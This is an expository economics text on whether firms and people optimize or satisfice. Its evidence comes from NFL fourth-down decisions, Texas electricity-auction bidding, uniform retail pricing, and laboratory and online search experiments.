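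Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, studied the fourth-down decision because Friedman's argument from competition should apply so well to it. Coaches in the National Football League (NFL) earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year. The same decision comes up in every game, and any coach can see what the others do. The decision also seems unlikely to affect a team's profits except through its chance of winning.

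To compare kicking with going for it, Romer needed to know how much it is worth to have the ball at each point on the field. He defined this value as the number of points by which an average team can expect to outscore an equal opponent from then on. Simon's house seller could work backward from his last day, but a team early in a game has no last play in sight, so the value of each position depends on the values of the positions that may follow it:

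value now = average of (net points scored before the next position + value of the next position)

The value of the next position counts as negative if the opponents have the ball. One can find the values by starting them all at zero, working out these averages from real games, putting the results back into the formula and repeating until the numbers stop changing. This is a form of dynamic programming, which splits a long chain of decisions into single steps. Romer used a statistical method that gives the same numbers, apart from some smoothing between neighbouring positions.

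His data came from 732 games in the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons. He used only first quarters, when the score and the clock have little effect on what a team should do. A team starting on its own 1-yard line could expect to be outscored by 1.6 points. This expected margin reached zero at the team's own 15-yard line and then rose by about a point every 18 yards. A touchdown was worth 6.4 points and a field goal 2.4, slightly less than they add to the score, because the opponents get the ball next.

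Suppose a team faces fourth down 2 yards from a touchdown. A field goal is almost certain and worth 2.4 points. Trying for a touchdown, worth 6.4 points, succeeds about 45 percent of the time. If it fails, the opponents start near their own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is therefore worth 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5, or about 3.7 points. It would be better than kicking even if it succeeded only one time in five, and it raises the chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points. In the first quarters Romer studied, teams were in this position nine times and kicked every time.

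Teams were nearly as cautious elsewhere. Romer's calculation favoured going for it on 1,068 first-quarter fourth downs, and teams kicked on 959 of them. It favoured kicking on 1,604, and teams went for it on nine. The optimizing model thus predicted 64 percent of the decisions correctly, while the rule "always kick" would have predicted 96 percent. A modeller could have proposed that rule without Romer's data, because Virgil Carter and Robert Machol had found in 1978 that teams were too conservative on fourth down.

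### Objections to Romer's calculation

A coach wants to win, not to score as many points as possible, so he might reasonably prefer three safe points to a gamble on seven. Romer estimated how much early points raise the chance of winning and found that 7 points were worth 2.4 times as much as 3, slightly more than the 2.33 you get by dividing 7 by 3. Teams were also too cautious when they were behind and should have welcomed risk. On 1,147 fourth downs later in the game, even the first-quarter calculation favored the trailing team going for it, but teams did so on only 596.

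Romer's averages might mislead if good teams reach good positions more often, but his values barely changed when he dropped the third of games with the clearest favourites. A more serious problem is that teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to measure the results directly, so he used third-down plays, on which defences might behave differently. The average result of 1,338 real fourth-down attempts, taken from all four quarters but excluding the last two minutes of each half, was almost exactly what he had predicted from third downs.

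That check also helps test whether coaches were acting on private information that the averages leave out, such as an injured lineman or a strong wind. If coaches were going for it only when they knew their chances were unusually good, these attempts should have done much better than average, but they did not. Romer also found no sign that a team loses momentum after a very bad play.

The calculation still seems to hold, but the mistake had a modest total effect. Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would win a team about one extra game every three seasons. This resembles the small pricing errors in the previous section. If every team kicks too often, none falls behind the others by doing so, and competition puts little pressure on them to change.

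### Preferences or mistakes

Coaches might have been optimizing something other than wins, since fans or owners may hate to see a gamble fail, or coaches may fear the blame. Romer calculated how strong this aversion to failure would have to be. With one yard to go, between the opponents' 35- and 40-yard lines, a punt leaves a team with a 51 percent chance of winning. Going for it succeeds 64 percent of the time and raises that chance to 57 percent, while failure lowers it to 47 percent, so the average is a little over 53 percent. Teams in this position punted or kicked about half the time. A coach who finds the choice close must care about three times as much about a fall in his chance of winning as about an equal rise.

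Coaches may instead have wanted to win but been misled by experience and intuition. Romer proposed distinguishing the two explanations by whether coaches' behaviour changed over time. Better data, computers and published analyses would gradually correct a mistake, but they would not change behaviour that came from unusual preferences.

In Romer's three seasons, teams went for it on about 13 percent of all fourth downs, and on only 4 percent in the first quarter. NFL teams have since become much more willing to go for it, especially from the late 2010s on, and clubs now employ analysts who calculate the odds. This fits the view that coaches had been making a mistake, but it isn't conclusive. Offences have also improved, which makes going for it more attractive even to coaches who ignore the analysts, and coaches may fear blame less once they can point to a calculation. The evidence would be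 stronger if teams had changed most in the situations where the calculated gain was largest.

### What practice can teach

NFL coaches had little experience of going for it on fourth down instead of kicking, even though a team faced about 130 fourth downs a season, far more than the number of penalties a soccer player takes. In the first quarter, a team went for it about once every 12 games, and never from the 2-yard line. Penalty kickers and goalkeepers use both sides all the time, so they can learn how well each one works.

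Penalty takers and football coaches differ even more in the feedback they get. A penalty taker knows within a second whether he has scored. On fourth downs where Romer recommended going for it, doing so gained 0.35 points on average, which raises the chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points. To detect a difference that small from wins and losses alone, a coach would need roughly 30,000 games with each choice. He will also remember a failed attempt that lost a game, but nobody can tell which games were lost because of a punt.

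A penalty taker also has an opponent who looks for his mistakes. If he split his shots evenly between the two sides, goalkeepers who noticed could always dive to his weak side and cut his scoring rate from 79.6 to 75.6 percent. Opponents can exploit only the errors they detect, which may be why tennis players can switch too often without being punished for it. A coach who punts too readily helps his opponents, but they can't do anything to exploit the mistake further, and they usually make it too.

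Calculation also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. A kicker can find the right mixture without knowing any game theory, by shooting a little more often to whichever side has been working. A coach has no such shortcut for finding the value of leaving the opponents on their own 2-yard line, because it depends on everything that may happen afterwards. Even so, the arithmetic for that case fits in a few lines, and any team could have paid someone to do it. Romer suggests that people without mathematical training had no reason to suspect the arithmetic would be worth doing.

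Like the penalty taker, the billiard player sees where every ball goes and can try the shot again at a slightly different angle. An economist can check for these conditions before seeing how well the optimizing model predicts, which provides the kind of advance warning that Simon wanted and Friedman's essay mostly lacked. Where the conditions are missing, experts may still come to behave optimally, but more likely because someone does the calculation than through practice.

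## Electricity companies bidding in Texas

Friedman's argument from competition is about firms. Unlike football teams, which stay in the league even if a coach loses his job for punting too often, firms can fail. Testing the argument requires knowing how much profit a firm could have made, which economists can rarely find out. They could in the wholesale electricity market that Texas opened in 2001, because they could calculate a company's best offer in each hour from its costs and its rivals' offers.

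The idea that competition can substitute for deliberate maximization slightly predates Friedman's essay. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximize profit and treating the economy as a process that selects among firms, however they make decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had filling stations. An observer who knew where the fuel was could predict which road would still have traffic, though none of the travellers had planned anything. But Alchian's firms need only a positive profit to survive, just as his travellers need only fuel and may still be on a slow road. Friedman made a stronger claim about the survivors, and the difference matters in Texas, where many firms made money but could have made much more.

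### The balancing market

Texas power companies sold most of their electricity through private contracts. A day ahead, each company told the grid operator, ERCOT, how much it planned to produce in every hour. When ERCOT needed more or less power than planned, for example because the afternoon was hotter or cooler than expected, it made up the difference in an auction called the balancing market, which handled 2 to 5 percent of all power.

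For each hour, a company submitted an offer curve with up to 40 steps, showing how much it would add to or cut from its planned output at each price. The operator added up the curves and found the price at which the offers matched its needs. Every company that added power received this price, even if it had asked for less. A company that cut its output paid the same price for the power it needed to meet its contracts.

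Suppose a company has covered its contracts and can produce extra power for $25 a megawatt-hour. Given its rivals' offers, it could sell 200 megawatts at $25 and would lose 20 megawatts of sales for every dollar it added to the price. Economists call this its residual demand, the demand left after its rivals' sales. At a price p, the company makes a profit of (p − 25)(700 − 20p) dollars an hour. Its profit is highest at $30, where it sells 100 megawatts and earns $500 an hour.

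The company doesn't know exactly how much power the operator will need, so it wants a curve that is right for any amount. The rule is

p − c = (S − Q)/b

where p is the price, c the cost of one more unit, S the amount the company offers at that price, Q the amount it still owes under its contracts, and b the sales it loses for each extra dollar. In the example Q is zero and b is 20, so the company should offer 20 megawatts for each dollar by which the price exceeds $25. If the operator needs another 200 megawatts, the same curve leads to a price of $35 and sales of 200 megawatts, which is again the most profitable result. As long as b stays the same, one curve is a best response for every level of demand.

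A contract fixes the price of the Q megawatts a company has agreed to supply, so the company gains nothing from a higher market price on them. If it produces less than Q, it has to buy the rest and wants a low price. It should therefore ask more than its cost for amounts above Q and less than its cost for amounts below Q, so its offer curve crosses its cost curve at Q. Companies kept their contracts secret, but Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, inferred Q from where the two curves crossed. They estimated costs from data on which plants were running, how efficiently each plant burned its fuel, and fuel prices. The method assumes that a company knows when to ask more than its cost and when to ask less, but not that it knows how much more or less to ask.

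Economists who study auctions usually infer a firm's costs from its bid, because they can't observe the costs directly. The inference assumes that the bid is a best response, so if the firm isn't optimizing, the inferred costs are wrong.

### What the companies earned

Hortaçsu and Puller studied the early-evening auction on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003, leaving out hours when overloaded power lines split the state into separate markets. They compared each of 35 companies' actual profit with what it would have earned from its best response and from making no offer. In the table, 100 percent means the company earned as much as it would have from its best response, and 0 percent means it earned only as much as it would have by making no offer.

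| Company | Attainable gain, dollars per hour | Actual gain, dollars per hour | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 3,422 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | 488 | 221 | 45% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | 2,214 | 820 | 37% |
| City of San Antonio | 1,241 | 290 | 23% |
| Central Power and Light | 2,407 | 185 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 2,380 | 140 | 6% |

Of the 35 companies, 22 captured 17 percent or less, and two of those would have done better to stay out. Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that firms with large stakes came close to maximizing profit. That fits Reliant, which owned 18 percent of the state's generating capacity, but not TXU, which owned 24 percent. Still, companies with more at stake did better on average. Among those that ran their own bidding, the share captured rose by about 9 percentage points for every additional 100 megawatts a company could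 profitably have traded.

Most companies made the same kind of mistake, asking too much for extra power and cutting their output only if the price fell very low. On one day in May 2002, Guadalupe could produce power for about $28 a megawatt-hour, but it offered no extra power below $33 and would not cut output until the price fell to $11. An economist who assumed that Guadalupe was optimizing would conclude that its plant was much more expensive to run than it was. Companies outside the top six traded in only 31 percent of the auctions, although trading would have been profitable in 89 percent.

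Companies had nearly all the information they needed to find the best response, even though they could not see their rivals' offers when they bid. The operator published the combined offers two days later. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated what each company would have earned if it had chosen the best response to its rivals' offers from three days earlier. This simple rule would have earned $1,193 an hour on average, compared with $1,204 with perfect hindsight.

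### Was better bidding worth the cost?

Dislike of risk cannot explain the poor bids, because the best curve gives the highest profit at every level of demand, and a cautious company should choose it too. Collusion is unlikely, since the small companies gave up most of their own sales and the large ones would have had to pay them for it. Municipal utilities bid about as well as investor-owned ones. Detailed curves take effort to write, and no company except Reliant used more than 13 of the 40 steps on average, but TXU captured only 60 percent of even the gain attainable with 12 steps.

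Hortaçsu and Puller favour another explanation, that good bidding costs money. Someone in the market told them that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The municipal utility in Denton could have gained only $31 an hour, or about $270,000 a year, from better bidding, so it was right not to set up such an operation. On this view, small companies maximize profit once the cost of good bidding is included. Economists call this optimization under costs, and it is probably the best defence of the optimizing model here.

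This explanation does not work for every company, however. Guadalupe was missing out on about $2,240 an hour, so a simple trading operation would have covered its running costs in about 450 such hours, or 5 percent of the year. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, estimated that best responses would have earned companies between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out. These figures are rough because they were extrapolated from a single evening hour, but even if they are much too high, a company that maximized profit after paying its traders would have hired some.

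Companies also learned slowly. Hortaçsu and Puller found that the share captured rose by about 10 percentage points a year, but Hortaçsu and colleagues found that companies offered essentially no more power in the second year than in the first. Several companies said they lacked the staff to check afterwards how well they had bid. They got little feedback on the sales they had missed.

### Bidding with limited foresight

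To predict the bids, Hortaçsu and colleagues used a cognitive hierarchy, a model in which players differ in how many steps of others' reasoning they anticipate. A level-0 company ignores its rivals and uses the auction only to cover its contracts, offering nothing more at any price. It is somewhat like a satisficer that stops once its obligations are met. A level-1 company assumes all its rivals are at level 0 and chooses its best response to them. A level-2 company assumes its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on up to level 20. Every company above level 0 optimizes, but it wrongly assumes that all its rivals think fewer steps ahead.

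Low-level companies ask too high a price because they expect their rivals to offer very little electricity. Suppose the company in the earlier example thinks it will lose only 5 megawatts of sales for each dollar the price rises, when it will lose 20. It then offers 5 megawatts for each dollar above $25. The price settles at $33, and the company sells 40 megawatts instead of 100 and earns $320 an hour instead of $500. Rivals asking more than $30 supply the other 60 megawatts, which the company could have produced for $25.

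Nobody can observe a company's level, so the model gives each company a probability of being at each one. The probabilities follow a Poisson distribution, which depends on a single number, here

exp(γ₀ + γ₁ × size)

where size is the amount that the company would trade if it bid optimally. For any values of γ₀ and γ₁, Hortaçsu and colleagues could calculate the offer each company would make at each level, and how probable that level was. They searched for the two values that made the average squared gap between predicted and actual offers as small as possible. They could do this only because they knew the companies' costs. Otherwise a high offer might have come from an expensive plant or from a low level of reasoning.

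The fitted model covers 12 companies and 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003. Larger companies had higher estimated levels. The smallest had about a 50 percent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 percent chance of being at level 1. Companies whose trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance also had higher estimated levels.

The hierarchy accounted for 67 percent of the variation in profits, against 49 percent for a model in which every company chose its best response. This comparison somewhat favours the hierarchy, because Hortaçsu and colleagues based their definition of level 0 partly on how the least successful companies bid. For a harder test, they refitted the hierarchy without the two months in autumn 2002 when a nuclear plant was shut down, then used it to predict profits in those months. It accounted for 56 percent of the variation, against 25 percent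 for the best-response model. They did not compare it with a simpler rule, such as assuming that each company would keep making its usual mistake, which might also have done well.

The shutdown also provided a test that does not depend on the model. With less nuclear power available, a company would lose fewer sales by raising its price. The three largest companies adjusted their offers accordingly, while the three smallest responded only to changes in their own costs.

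Ariel Pakes (2017) noted that an early version of the study had to make detailed assumptions that nobody had tested. Hortaçsu and colleagues call the hierarchy an "as-if" model of how the companies were managed, and do not claim that managers reason in numbered steps. Friedman defended maximization in the same way. When the researchers visited the companies, they found that the large ones had trading floors, special software and several employees with doctorates. Staff at the small ones knew the engineering of their plants but had little time for the auction, and did not seem to think in terms of residual demand.

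### Different advice for a regulator

A regulator would want the cheapest plants to produce the power. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that production for the balancing market cost 27 percent more than if every company had offered power at cost. The six most successful bidders, including Reliant, TXU and Calpine, accounted for 19 percent of this waste, and overpriced offers from the other companies accounted for 81 percent. The estimate covers only 62 auctions, mostly from the market's first six months. The optimizing model doesn't predict most of the waste, because it predicts that small companies will offer power at close to cost. A regulator who relied on it would try to limit the market power of the large companies, but a simpler auction or shared bidding for the small ones might save more.

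In the cognitive hierarchy model, if the six smallest of the 12 companies bid with the sophistication of the median one, production costs would fall by about 7 percent when the operator needed extra power and 18 percent when it needed less.

It also changes the advice on mergers. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated mergers in which the larger company takes over the bidding for both and no plant becomes cheaper to run. If everyone were already bidding optimally, such a merger would bring more market power and no benefit, so a regulator should oppose it. The hierarchy predicts these changes in production costs:

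| Companies that merge | When the operator needs more power | When it needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest | +18.4% | +48.7% |

A merger between the smallest and the largest company would lower costs because the large company's traders would put the small company's cheap plants to use. The other mergers are still harmful in both models. The simulation leaves out the contracts through which companies sell most of their power, so it can't be used to decide whether a regulator should approve a full merger.

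### Why competition left poor bidders in business

By 2005, after four years of trading, only one of the 12 companies had changed owners. That company, Central Power and Light, had captured 8 percent of its attainable gain, but several companies that bid just as badly kept the same owners. This fits Alchian's theory better than Friedman's. A company that gained almost nothing in the balancing market could still make a good profit on its contracts.

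The economist Sidney Winter examined the conditions under which competition would leave only maximizers, first in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and later with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Some firm must already be maximizing, by luck or by design, because competition can only select from the firms that exist. Reliant came close enough to maximizing to meet this condition. Firms must also keep their routines. If a company bids well one year by chance and badly the next, its growth doesn't spread good bidding. The Texas companies met this condition too, since each kept making the same kind of error.

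The argument also requires profits to turn into growth, and this condition fails in Texas. Reliant could not win Guadalupe's contracts by bidding better in the balancing market, and new power plants take years to build. Even where firms reinvest their profits, maximizers can be very slow to take over the market. If maximizers grow by 5 percent a year and other firms by 4 percent, and each group starts with half the market, the maximizers will need about 230 years to reach a 90 percent share.

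Conditions would have to stay much the same all that time. Nelson and Winter pointed out that the most profitable decision rule can change with market conditions, so competition can begin to favour one rule and then switch to another. Texas replaced the whole design of its electricity market in 2010.

### One price in every store

The Texas market was new, so Friedman could reasonably have argued that firms there needed more time to behave optimally. American retail chains have had decades, yet DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers' price sensitivity varies widely between places.

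In the simplest textbook model, a store that maximizes profit charges its cost times e/(e − 1), where e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If a product costs the store $1, it should charge $2 when e is 2 and $1.50 when e is 3. A chain that charges $1.75 in both kinds of store gives up some profit in each. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain loses $16 million in profit a year by not adjusting its prices to each store.

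The optimizing model did better at comparing chains, since it broadly predicted the differences between their average prices. An economist could therefore use it to explain why one chain is more expensive than another, but not to predict how a chain's prices will differ between two towns.

People in the industry often attributed uniform prices to managerial inertia or concern for the brand's image. Some of the $16 million is not really a loss if customers would resent paying more than people in the next town, or if a chain's commitment to one price makes its rivals less inclined to undercut it locally. But if the reason is inertia, competition has done little to correct it, because most of a chain's rivals price the same way.

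The choice of model matters for more than the chains' profits. In the working-paper version, *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2017), DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that uniform pricing may significantly raise the prices poorer households pay relative to richer ones, and make prices respond less to a local recession. An economist who assumed that every store set its own profit-maximizing price would miss both effects.

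## Searching a list for the best price

A small electricity company in Texas could defend its poor bids by saying that better ones would have cost more than they earned. Anyone who stops looking before finding the best alternative can make a similar argument. If checking each alternative takes time or money, the best plan may be to take the first one that is good enough, and satisficing would then be a form of optimization. Researchers can examine this claim using a list of offers, because they can calculate where a searcher should stop and compare that with where people do stop.

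### Where an optimizer stops

Suppose someone is selling an old book and has an unlimited list of possible buyers. Getting an offer from the next buyer costs the seller c = $0.50 in time and trouble. The offers, x, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, so higher offers are rarer, and the chance that an offer exceeds v is e^(−v/4).

If the seller already holds an offer of r, one more look gains him x − r when the next offer is higher and nothing when it is lower. Looking again is worthwhile as long as the average gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal at the reservation value, the aspiration level that would be optimal given the cost of looking further:

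c = E[max(x − r, 0)]

(E stands for the average over all possible offers.) In this example the next offer beats r with probability e^(−r/4), and when it does, it beats it by $4 on average, however large r is. The condition is therefore

0.50 = 4e^(−r/4)

which gives r = 4 ln 8, or $8.32. One offer in eight is that high, so the seller needs eight looks on average, which cost him $4. The offer he accepts averages $12.32, leaving a net gain of $8.32. The net gain equals the reservation value because a seller who holds exactly $8.32 has no reason to prefer taking it to starting the search again.

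A satisficer may choose some other aspiration level k. His net gain then averages k + 4 − 0.50e^(k/4):

| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (takes the first offer) | 1 | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| $6 | 4.5 | $10.00 | $7.76 |
| $8.32 | 8 | $12.32 | $8.32 |
| $12 | 20.1 | $16.00 | $5.96 |

Moderate errors cost the seller little. He earns within 5 percent of the maximum with any level between about $6.40 and $10, for the same reason that a firm loses little by slightly mispricing its product. Large errors are costly, especially when the level is too high. Setting the level $3.68 too high, at $12, costs him $2.36, while setting it $3.68 too low costs him $1.27. Above about $14.40, he spends more on looking than he gets for the book.

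The seller can also find the right aspiration level without algebra. Simon conceded in his Nobel lecture that satisficing with an adaptable aspiration level might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice with the costs of search included. Suppose the seller starts by taking the first offer for each book and clears an average of $3.50. He makes that his aspiration level and then clears $6.30. If he keeps raising the level to his latest average, the average rises to $7.89, then $8.30, then $8.32. He needs only a record of what he earned and spent, though he must sell enough books at each level to get a reliable average.

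An economist who sees someone accept the first offer above $8 can't tell whether this person is optimizing or satisficing. The models differ in how the lowest offer the person will accept responds when the problem changes. An optimizer's level should move as soon as the cost of searching or the odds of a better offer change, and should stay put when something irrelevant changes. A satisficer's level depends on experience and habit, so it may lag behind relevant changes or move in response to irrelevant ones.

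### Sums written in words

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested this on students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a sum such as "four plus eight minus three minus one". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven operations. The amounts followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, as in the example above, and the students saw a graph of it in the instructions. At the end of the session, each student received the value of the options they had chosen in two randomly selected rounds.

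In the ordinary version, 22 subjects made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in about 38 percent of rounds and lost an average of $3.12 a round. They missed it in 7 percent of rounds with ten easy sums and 65 percent of rounds with forty hard ones. A model in which people always choose the best option therefore works well for the shortest, easiest list but badly for the longest, hardest one.

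A failure rate does not show why people fail, so Caplin and colleagues also ran a version in which 76 subjects faced 1,066 lists and the computer recorded their provisional choices. Subjects could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The computer picked a moment at random, and only the option selected at that moment counted. Because subjects did not know the moment in advance, they had an incentive to keep their selection on the best option they had found so far.

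The first of satisficing's two predictions about these records is that people evaluate options one at a time and switch only to something better. Subjects switched to a worse option at least once in only 10 percent of the recorded rounds and 8 percent of the ordinary ones, where they could also click on options before deciding. Of the 76 subjects, 68 switched to better options more consistently than 95 percent of simulated subjects who switched at random. Longer lists made the real subjects much more likely to miss the best option but hardly any more likely to switch to a worse one.

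The other prediction is that people stop once they hold an option above some fixed level and otherwise go on. To estimate that level, Caplin and colleagues assumed that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same one, apart from random variation. They ignored stops where the subject had already found the best option, since such a subject may have looked at everything. The estimates were:

| Options in the list | Easy sums, ordinary choice | Easy sums, recorded choice | Hard sums, ordinary choice | Hard sums, recorded choice |
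|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | $10.17 | $8.41 | $6.34 |
| 20 | $11.73 | $11.22 | $8.39 | $8.92 |
| 40 | $16.38 | $15.15 | $10.39 | $10.07 |

In the recorded rounds, fixed levels of this kind matched 78 to 90 percent of subjects' decisions to stop or continue, depending on the list, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The two experiments gave levels within $1.25 of each other in five of the six cases, so someone could have used the level from one experiment to predict the other reasonably well. This is a reply to Friedman, who would object that the levels come from the choices they are meant to explain.

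The records also show the order in which subjects searched, for which Simon had no theory. Fifty-three percent of subjects worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In another experiment that mixed easy and hard sums in one list, subjects also tended to start with the easy ones.

Subjects' failures to find the best option are hard to explain as arithmetic mistakes by people who looked at every option and tried to choose the best. Caplin and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a model in which people see each value with a random error and choose the one that looks highest. The fitted errors were implausibly large. For forty easy sums, their standard deviation was about $3.50, while the average option was worth $4. Even so, the model predicted too few failures. For forty hard sums in the recorded version, it predicted that subjects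 would miss the best option 44 percent of the time and lose $2.48 a round, but they missed it 81 percent of the time and lost $8.30. Errors of that size would also have caused many more switches to worse options than subjects made.

How long subjects searched depended on what they found, rather than on a set time limit. They stopped quickly if they found a high value straight away, and searched longest if they kept finding only slightly better options.

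### Did the stopping level move as it should?

All this is consistent with an optimizer who takes into account the effort of reading sums. His reservation value should be lower when the sums are harder, because each one takes more effort to read, and subjects' levels were lower for hard sums at every list length.

The length of the list does not appear in the equation for r, because the gain from checking one more option depends only on what the searcher already holds and what that option may be worth. Yet for easy sums in ordinary choice, the level rose from $10.05 with ten options to $16.38 with forty. For both levels to be optimal, reading one sum would have to cost about 32 cents in the short list and 6 cents in the long one, though the sums were equally hard.

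The best option averages about $11.70 in a list of ten and about $17 in a list of forty. Subjects may have aimed for something close to the best that a list of that length usually contains. Caplin and colleagues suggest instead that subjects may have explored longer lists out of habit, even though they already knew the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know the range of values, so a longer list is worth exploring to learn what is available.

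The sharpest test uses the random moment in the recorded version. The computer was more likely to pick an early moment than a late one, so the longer a subject searched, the less likely a new find was to count. If J is the chance that it still counts, the optimal level satisfies

c/J = E[max(x − r, 0)]

and r must fall as J falls. With the 50-cent cost of the earlier example, r would start at $8.32 and drop to about $5.80 after 30 seconds. Before the minute was up it would reach zero, and the subject should stop with whatever he had.

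Caplin and colleagues looked for this decline by comparing options a subject stopped with and options he held while he went on searching. If the level is fixed, the option he stopped with should always be worth more. If the level falls, it must be worth more only when he stopped earlier in its round than he chose to keep searching in the other option's round, because it met a higher level than the one the other option missed. The fixed-level prediction was wrong in 24 percent of the comparisons it covers. The falling-level prediction covers fewer comparisons and was wrong in 32 percent of them, so allowing the level to fall did not improve the description.

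That is good evidence against an optimizer who recalculates by the second, but subjects did not ignore the incentive altogether. In four of the six cases, their level was lower in the recorded version than in ordinary choice. They also failed in 43.6 percent of rounds on average, compared with 39.5 percent for another group who made ordinary choices under the same two-minute limit. They seem to have lowered their level somewhat for the whole task and then kept it there, which is closer to Simon's satisficer than to an optimizer.

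### Buying books on the web

Satisficing describes shoppers less well outside the laboratory. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) examined what shoppers looked at before they bought. A shopper who knows the range of prices and searches one shop at a time should buy on finding a low price. But shoppers went back to shops they had already visited, and the prices they saw did not affect whether they kept looking. Their browsing records better fit a plan to visit a fixed number of shops and then choose.

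The economist George Stigler used such a plan in 1961, in the paper that brought search into standard economics. His buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask, choosing the number at which one more would cost as much as it is likely to save. For the old book, the nth offer raises the expected best offer by $4/n, so a seller following this plan should get seven or eight offers and take the highest. He would clear $6.87 on average, less than a satisficer who takes the first offer of at least $6, because he keeps asking even after a very good offer and stops even after a run of bad ones. The web data are therefore evidence against satisficing, but they don't show that shoppers search optimally.

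Web browsing data are also hard to interpret. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, a set of lecture slides by Dean (2017), describes records of 152,000 web users and what they paid for books. The users bought from the cheapest shop 63 percent of the time. On average, they paid $2.60 more than the lowest price available and $1.99 more than the lowest price among the shops they had visited, so most of the loss did not come from stopping too soon. They may have cared about delivery or trusted some shops more than others. If so, a test based on price alone would reject satisficing even if they were doing it. Dean warns that the data have little power to distinguish between the models.

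As with the Texas power plants, an economist who assumes the wrong kind of optimization gets the wrong cost of search, and the difference can be large. *Returns to Consumer Search*, a study of eBay, cites estimates that Hong and Shum made in 2006 from online book prices alone. The median cost of one search is $2.32 if buyers search a fixed number of shops, but $29.40 if they search one at a time and stop optimally. The higher figure is hard to believe for looking at another web page.

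### Counting the cost of thought

Many economists have followed Stigler in treating limits as costs. Rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, treats attention the same way. It assumes people choose how much information to take in, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Suppose one of two products is worth $10 to a buyer and the other $6, and he can't tell which is which without studying them. If attention costs λ dollars a bit, the theory says that he should study them just enough to pick the better one with probability

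2^(10/λ) / (2^(10/λ) + 2^(6/λ))

When λ is $2, this is 32/40, or 80 percent. He takes in about 0.28 bits, which costs him 56 cents, and ends up with $8.64 on average. He would end up with $8 if he guessed or if he studied the products until he was certain. A buyer who picks the worse product one time in five may therefore be optimizing. The theory makes the testable prediction that he would choose wrongly only 6 percent of the time if the products differed by $8 instead of $4. But nobody can observe λ, so an economist has to fix it in advance, like an aspiration level.

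Some economists conclude that Simon added little to standard theory. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, quotes a summary of their reasoning by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who rejects it. They reason that bounded rationality is just satisficing, and satisficing is just search with the costs counted, so bounded rationality only slightly adjusts the theory of optimal search. Callebaut replies that satisficing is only one kind of bounded rationality, and that in most natural problems neither a machine nor a brain can compute the best choice. Selling the old book is an exception because the seller can value an offer by reading it, and the best stopping rule can be written in one line.

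Simon objected that counting the costs makes the agent's problem harder. The agent was supposed to be unable to optimize because of his limits, but now he has to work out the costs and benefits of thinking more accurately on top of everything he had to work out before. The book seller with limits needs to know the odds of every offer and solve an equation, whereas without limits he would only have to take the highest offer.

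If calculation is costly, an optimizer must decide how much of it to do, but that decision also takes calculation, so he must decide how much to do for that, and so on without end. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) credits the economist John Conlisk with pointing out this regress in 1996. A book seller who settles for $6 could gain at most 56 cents a book by finding the best level. If the algebra costs him more than he would gain, he shouldn't do it, but he has to do it to find out how much he would gain.

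Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, avoid the regress by assuming that the agent does not reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and only an observer describes the result as a trade-off. In their example, an agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. Each extra draw helps less than the last. With numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best plan is to stop after about 35 draws, though the agent does not calculate this.

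This solves the logical problem but doesn't explain why an agent that can't calculate the best stopping point should stop anywhere near it. Some other process, such as practice, evolution or competition, has to bring it there, and earlier cases showed that practice and competition often fail to. The book seller has such a process because he keeps adjusting his level to his past earnings, but a person buying a first house has no earlier purchases to learn from.

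Barton Lipman offered a related defence in 1999, arguing that the harder problem is only the economist's way of representing an agent with limits, and that nobody claims the agent solves it. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, reply that this repeats Friedman's as-if assumption. They are right, but that doesn't refute the model, since Friedman would accept it if it predicted well. In the laboratory, the model predicted the effect of harder sums but not of longer lists or passing time.

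Charles Manski (2017) tried to determine when a person should optimize, satisfice or not deliberate at all. He assumed that the person knows the lowest and highest possible payoffs but not the odds. The person chooses the plan that minimizes his largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what he gets and the most he could have had. Suppose payoffs lie between 1 and 100, and it costs 10 to find out whether any option reaches a chosen aspiration level. Setting the level halfway between the current bounds halves the range each time. Three rounds narrow it from 99 to about 12 and cost 30, so the largest possible regret is about 42. Finding the best option outright is better if it costs less than that.

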